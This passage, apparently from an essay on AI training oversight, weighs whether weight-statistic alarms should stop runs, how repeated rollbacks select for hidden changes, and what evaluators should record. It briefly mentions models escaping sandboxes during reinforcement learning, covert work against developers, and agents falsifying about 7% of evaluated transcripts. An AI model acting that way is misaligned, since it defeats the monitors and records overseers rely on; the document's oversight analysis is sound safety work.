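Developers mostly schedule safety evaluations by date, amount of computation or stage of development. Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4 took effect in July 2026) and publishes risk reports that cover its models up to a stated date. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

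METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. Reviews that arrive this late can correct a company's judgement, but they can't help with an alarm in a 60-day run.

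In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Developers who follow the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. This part of the code applies to models with systemic risk, and the EU's AI Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below that threshold.

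OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

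*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a more recent proposal to require developers to show adequate safeguards at a series of thresholds. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, would be one measure of when a model reaches a threshold. Open-1B's final loss of 2.58, for example, is a perplexity of about 13. Perplexity tracks a model's general progress, but it would miss any change that the loss curve misses.

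None of these triggers is an unexplained change in a weight statistic. Requiring a stop at every weight alarm would be premature, because nobody knows how many of the alarms would be false. It would be easier to run an extra evaluation after an alarm. Scheduled evaluations should still go ahead when there is no alarm, since behaviour can change without moving the charted statistics.

### Should an alarm be able to stop the run?

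The argument for stopping is that a fault does more damage the longer it continues. In the run that Bergsma and colleagues examined, about 30% of training passed between the first sign of the numerical error and the visible rise in loss.

Suppose an alarm has a chance p of being real, and ignoring a real change would waste a share H of the run. If stopping prevents all of that waste and takes a share C of the run, it is worth it when

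p × H > C

| Chance that the alarm is real | Waste that justifies a 2,000-step rollback | Waste that justifies a one-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 4% of the run | 15% of the run |
| 1 in 14 | 6% of the run | 23% of the run |
| 1 in 2,500 | 11 entire runs | 42 entire runs |

Even a one-day pause would have been worthwhile for a fault like the one Bergsma and colleagues found, provided the control limits were well chosen. Stopping at every alarm would not be justified with three-sigma limits, however much compute a fault might waste.

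The less demanding checks raise the chance that a remaining alarm is real. Suppose they dismiss 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones. An alarm that had a one in nine chance of being real then has about a one in two chance if the checks don't dismiss it. Stopping the run at the first alarm and investigating afterwards therefore makes little sense unless waiting is dangerous.

The danger of waiting depends mostly on what the model can do during training. In pre-training, the model only predicts text. Another day of training may waste compute, but any harm to the outside world would come later, when somebody uses the model. The team can investigate a saved copy while the run continues, and hold back the finished model if the alarm is still unexplained. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model runs programs and may find a way out of its sandbox, so harm could occur during the run.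 This makes an automatic stop easier to defend, especially if a behavioural monitor also raises an alarm.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing or required "to hold it back when something looks wrong". Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. OpenAI went further and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes the stronger containment it had in place when it resumed. Both companies were willing to stop for broad safety reasons, but a similar delay would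 be harder to defend if the only reason for it were a number that nobody could interpret.

Checking alarms takes modest compute compared with the monitoring companies already do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Two short replays for each of 20 alarms would take about 4.4% of the hypothetical run. Loss of engineers' trust may be a bigger problem. If the first ten stops turn out to be unnecessary, engineers will probably resist the eleventh, even if that alarm is real.

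### Rolling back until the chart is quiet

Repeated rollbacks create another problem. Suppose a stretch of training tends to reorganize the network. In 80% of attempts, the reorganization happens and shows on the chart. In 10%, it happens without showing, and in the other 10%, it doesn't happen.

A team that never rolled back would end up with the hidden reorganization 10% of the time. A team that rolls back after every alarm discards all the visible cases and continues only with the quiet ones, half of which contain the hidden reorganization. In general, if v is the chance of a visible change and h the chance of a hidden one, the share of final models with the hidden change is

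h / (1 − v)

The average number of attempts is 1 / (1 − v), or five in this example. Rolling back until the chart raises no alarm therefore multiplies the probability of the hidden change by that number.

The rollbacks still help, because they lower the chance of any reorganization from 90% to 50%. But a quiet chart is now much weaker evidence that no reorganization happened. If only one stretch in a hundred is under this kind of pressure, a quiet chart on the first attempt leaves about a 0.1% chance of a hidden reorganization. After four alarms in a row, the pressure is almost certainly present, and a quiet chart on the next attempt leaves about a 50% chance of a hidden reorganization.

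Limiting the number of attempts helps. With a limit of three, the hidden change can become at most three times as likely, and in this example its share is 24%. In about half of all cases, the third attempt also raises an alarm, and the team has to look for the cause. K2-Horizon's loss monitor had no such limit and resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times.

Changing the training settings until the chart stops raising alarms would be a stronger form of selection. Adding the charted statistic to the training objective would be stronger still, because every training step would push the weights toward solutions that keep the statistic normal. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same concern about interpretability tools, because rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could make those descriptions less useful for audits.

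A team can reduce the problem by rolling back only when it has found something to fix. It can also hold a few statistics and tests out of the alarm system and use them only to check the result, much as it holds text out of training to measure the loss.

### Who should be told, and what to record

If the 20 alarms followed the priority targets for chemical plants, 16 would be low priority, three medium and one high. The chart's owner could handle the low-priority alarms alone. An alarm still unexplained after the replays should go to the head of the run and the safety team. If the model's behaviour has also changed, someone with authority to stop the run needs to know immediately. That person should not be judged only on finishing the run on time.

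Outside evaluators are beginning to get access to this kind of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has begun receiving employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations that will assess its models and safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs by analysing the models' internals. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read its monitoring records. Apollo Research, which studies whether models could covertly work against their developers, will see records of interventions in training.

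Mowshowitz points out that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A rollback after a weight alarm is an intervention in training, so evaluators with this access could still ask why it happened.

They can only judge the decision if the record is complete. For each alarm, the record should contain:

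- the statistic, its limits and how the team set them
- the checkpoints from before and after the alarm
- every cause the team checked, with the result
- every replay and rollback, including the abandoned attempts
- the decision, the reasons for it and the person who made it

The models in training should not be able to edit this record. Henry reports that after the July incident, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The record should also include false alarms, so that the team can start its next run with a measured false alarm rate.
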